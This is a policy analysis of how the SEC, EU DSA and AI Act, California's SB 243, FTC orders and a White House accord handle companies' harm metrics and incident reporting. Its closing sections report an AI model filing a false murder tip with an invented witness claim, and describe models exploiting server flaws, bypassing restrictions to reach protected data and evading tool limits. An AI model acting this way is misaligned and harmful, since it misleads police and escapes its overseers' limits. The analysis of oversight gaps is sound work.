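In January 2020 the SEC issued its *Commission Guidance on Management’s Discussion and Analysis*, which took effect that February. It covers performance metrics that public companies use in the part of their financial reports where managers discuss the results. According to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020), a company should define each metric clearly and explain how it calculates the metric, why investors should find it useful and how managers use it.

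The guidance also says that a company that changes how it calculates a metric should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how much the change affected the figures. If the effect is large enough, the company may have to recalculate earlier years as well. Under guidance like this, Wells Fargo would have found it hard to add remittance accounts to its cross-sell ratio in 2013 without disclosing it.

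SEC staff enforce these expectations partly by letter. JD Supra reproduces one such exchange with News Corporation. The company had quoted figures such as unique users and broadcast churn (the rate at which subscribers leave) on calls with investors, and the staff asked it to discuss these measures in its financial reports, with figures for earlier periods, or explain why it didn't need to. They did not ask for the customer records behind the figures. The company agreed to add comparative figures.

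The SEC's guidance has two weaknesses for anyone worried about harm. It is meant to protect investors, so it calls for disclosing a change to a metric only if the change is material to them. A chatbot company could halve its count of harmful conversations by redefining "harmful", and investors might not care. The guidance also applies only to companies that file public reports and choose to use the metric there. A count of harms can qualify, since the SEC's examples of metrics include the number of data breaches.

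A company can also supply a misleading definition. Wells Fargo, for example, told the SEC that its ratio counted products "used" by customers. Requiring a company to define a metric doesn't guarantee that the definition is true, so someone has to compare it with the accounts.

### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders the best chance of finding harms that companies have renamed in their metrics. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess the risks their services create, including risks to children and to users' mental well-being, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditor access to the relevant data.

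The European Commission can require a company to hand over data and explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. A company that replies with misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. Under a similar rule, Wells Fargo would have risked a fine by telling regulators that idle accounts were "used".

Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to request unpublished data, if a national regulator approves them and their project concerns the risks the law covers. A researcher could in principle request Meta's surveys of teenagers and compare them with its prevalence figures, without waiting for an insider to go public, as Béjar did in 2023. But the researcher would first have to know that the surveys exist. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they can provide, but no one could tell from a vague entry such as "user research" that 13%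 of young teenagers had reported unwanted advances.

Access also depends on enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Companies will presumably resist requests for nonpublic data more strongly.

The law lets each company choose how it measures a risk. A platform can assess bullying by the share of views that go to bullying content, and an auditor may accept this as reasonable. But the Commission doesn't have to accept the company's measure of success, as its preliminary findings on TikTok's screen time tools suggest. The main gap for chatbots is that these duties apply only if the service counts as a large platform or search engine.

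### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those classed as posing "systemic risk", must document how they evaluate the models, including the criteria and metrics they use. Developers give these documents to the EU's AI Office when it asks for them, so the public may never see the definitions, but a regulator could compare an old version with a new one.

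These developers must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The law defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

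The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. They also agree to keep records of incidents for at least five years. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the law requires companies to report whether or not they sign.

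The list of harms would not include flattery, however common it was. But the word "indirectly" could cover a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, if the developer accepts that the chatbot contributed. OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death, and a company that denies causing a death can argue that it need not report it. The number of serious incidents reported will therefore depend partly on how developers judge their own responsibility.

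### What SB 243 counts

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, regulates companion chatbots. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law covers AI systems that offer human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with several exemptions. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service, and must publish the protocol's details.

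From July 1, 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) lists the contents, which include the protocols and one number, the count of crisis referral notifications the operator issued the year before. The office must post data from the reports online, and people injured by a violation can sue, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

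The number is hard to interpret, for the same reason as the heater company's injury rate. Suppose each operator sends one referral to every suicidal user it detects:

Operator A: 1,000 suicidal users × 90% detected = 900 referrals

Operator B: 3,000 suicidal users × 30% detected = 900 referrals

Operator A has 1,000 suicidal users and misses 100 of them, while Operator B has 3,000 and misses 2,100, so both report 900. An operator whose detector never works would report zero and look safest. If the figure rises in 2028, it could mean that users are more distressed, that the operator has improved its detector, or that it has started repeating the notice in every message.

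A referral count also leaves out any harmful replies in the same conversation, as OpenAI's count in the Raine case did.

California's law requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but Daily Journal points out that it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two operators could therefore use different thresholds and both comply. According to an analysis by the California State Senate, the reports can't include anything that identifies a user. This is right for reports whose contents go online, but it prevents the office from checking the count against conversations. California could fix much of this by also requiring each operator to report its number of users and an independent estimate of how many suicidal users its detector misses.

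### The FTC's orders to seven companies

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The agency can require such answers to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC asked each company how it makes money from users' engagement, and how it measures, tests and monitors harmful effects before and after release. Asking both questions together is useful because the answers might show that a company counts as engagement the same conversations it flags as harmful. The FTC would then have evidence that the company counts harm as success, without relying on a published safety score. The FTC can also demand documents, which could show how a definition changed between drafts, as the SEC found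 with Wells Fargo's "active" and "dynamic" ratios.

The public may wait years for the results. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In that time a chatbot company could replace its models and metrics several times, so a one-off study can't replace a yearly report. The law also restricts what the agency can publish about trade secrets and confidential business information.

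### The White House timetable

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under deadlines the White House announced on December 3, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

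None of these commitments mentions metrics. The auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which could mean reading large numbers of conversations or only the company's summary of them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the most specific commitment, that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would not cover a chatbot that flatters people or discourages them from leaving.

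Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The word "internal" in "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own standards. An auditor who checks a company only against those standards could approve a narrow definition.

Still, the companies will sign contracts with their auditors, and a contract can grant access that no law requires. A useful contract would let the auditor choose the sample of source records, recode it blind and publish the result. Meta's August settlement with the states gives an auditor broad access, so at least one of the six companies has agreed to something similar.

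### A false murder tip

An event that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 is a good test of these rules. On July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was completing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form, which Claude filled in and submitted.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

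The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7 and called the delay "unacceptable".

None of the six rules would clearly have required Anthropic to report this. The SEC guidance concerns metrics, and one tip in a spam folder is not material to investors. The Digital Services Act does not generally require reporting of a developer's failed tests. SB 243 requires companies to report the number of crisis referrals, and this test involved no user in distress. Anthropic was not one of the seven companies that received FTC orders.

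The AI Act comes closer, assuming Haiku 4.5 is powerful enough for the Act's reporting duty to apply. But nobody died or suffered serious harm, and no infrastructure failed. If the same tip had gone to police in Paris and led them to arrest an innocent person, Anthropic might have had to report a breach of fundamental rights. Claude would have behaved identically in both cases, so a definition based on outcomes makes the incident count depend partly on what happens after the model acts, such as whether a spam filter blocks its message.

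The code's deadlines would not have helped much either, because they start when the developer learns of its model's involvement. 72 days passed before Anthropic found the tip, and nine more before it told the police. A 15-day deadline would have applied only to those nine days. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in outside sources such as news and police reports, but the police didn't know about this one.

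The White House wording fits best, since the accord's controls are meant to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Even that is arguable, because anyone may open a public tip form, so the access was ordinary and only the false statement was a problem. Even if the wording does apply, the published commitments include no duty to report incidents.

### What Anthropic called it

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four categories: Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, working around restrictions to reach protected data, and using URL shorteners to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved US government websites and notified each agency.

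"Submitting a sensitive form" is accurate, but a reader who saw only that phrase and a count would not guess that it included an invented witness in a murder case. Anthropic also describes most of the behavior in the report as "persistence", by which it means that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. People usually admire persistence. The word also fits the false tip badly, because the instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, though Anthropic didn't apply it to every case.

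This is much less serious than coding suicide attempts as "emotional lability", because Anthropic printed what Claude wrote next to the mild category name, so readers have the facts they need to disagree with the label. Anthropic left out the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That limit is reasonable, but it makes the cases harder to check.

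Anthropic's judgment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" is probably right about the cases it had found, but its search for cases is less reliable. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published a month earlier, explains how the company had missed a break-in by one of its models. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, which they came across while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

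Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found no further cases "of similar or worse severity". That statement could be true even if the false tip had been among the 481 million, because Anthropic considers such behavior much less severe than a break-in. To use this result, a regulator would need to know where Anthropic set the severity threshold and how many cases fell just below it.

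### Trade secrets, cost and frozen definitions

Companies object that their metrics are trade secrets. That is a fair reason not to publish some details, such as the exact weights on each score used to train a chatbot, which competitors could copy. Publishing a detector's rules could also help people evade it. But most of the definitions in this report would have been useless to a competitor. A rival bank, for example, would have gained little from learning that Wells Fargo counted idle debit cards. The Digital Services Act sensibly lets companies remove confidential material from the public version of an audit but gives the regulator all of it. A company can also object to a researcher's data request to protect confidential information, but it has to propose another way to provide the data.

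The cost objection is stronger for small companies. A start-up with five employees can't afford a yearly audit, and a rule that required one would mostly protect large competitors. The EU laws largely avoid this by reserving their heaviest duties for the biggest platforms and most powerful models. SB 243's reporting duty has no size threshold, but a yearly count costs little. The objection is weak for large developers, because the review of 400 conversations in the previous section would take about 100 hours of coders' time, and Anthropic has already searched 481 million transcripts.

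The objection that rules freeze definitions deserves the most attention. If every change brings paperwork and suspicion, a company may keep a bad definition because replacing it with a good one is riskier. The US drug use survey found millions of missing cases of opioid use disorder only because its designers changed whom they asked, which a rule requiring the old method would have prevented.

Requiring companies to disclose changes has less of this effect, if any. Under the SEC's approach, a company may redefine a metric whenever it likes, provided it explains material changes and shows how they affected the numbers. SB 243 is more vulnerable to the objection because the law names the figure to report. If referral counts turn out to be a poor measure, operators can voluntarily report a better one, but only legislators can require them to.

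A fourth objection is that disclosure punishes the companies that look hardest for harms. If a rule covers only what a company already knows, the easiest way to comply is not to look. Anthropic searched its logs, found the false tip and told the police, which led to a week of headlines about a fake murder tip. A developer that never read its logs would have had nothing to disclose and no bad press. Meta would also have avoided awkward questions about its survey of teenagers if it had never run it.

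Regulators can reduce that advantage by requiring companies to search for incidents as well as report them, and to publish how many records they searched. Readers could then see that "no incidents in 481 million transcripts" is stronger evidence than "no incidents in 200". Aviation regulators deal with a related problem by collecting confidential reports of near misses, so that pilots can describe harmless mistakes without fear of publicity. A similar system for AI could have accepted a report of the false tip, which no current definition of an incident clearly covers. But it would need a rule for deciding which of a model's millions of odd actions are worth reporting.
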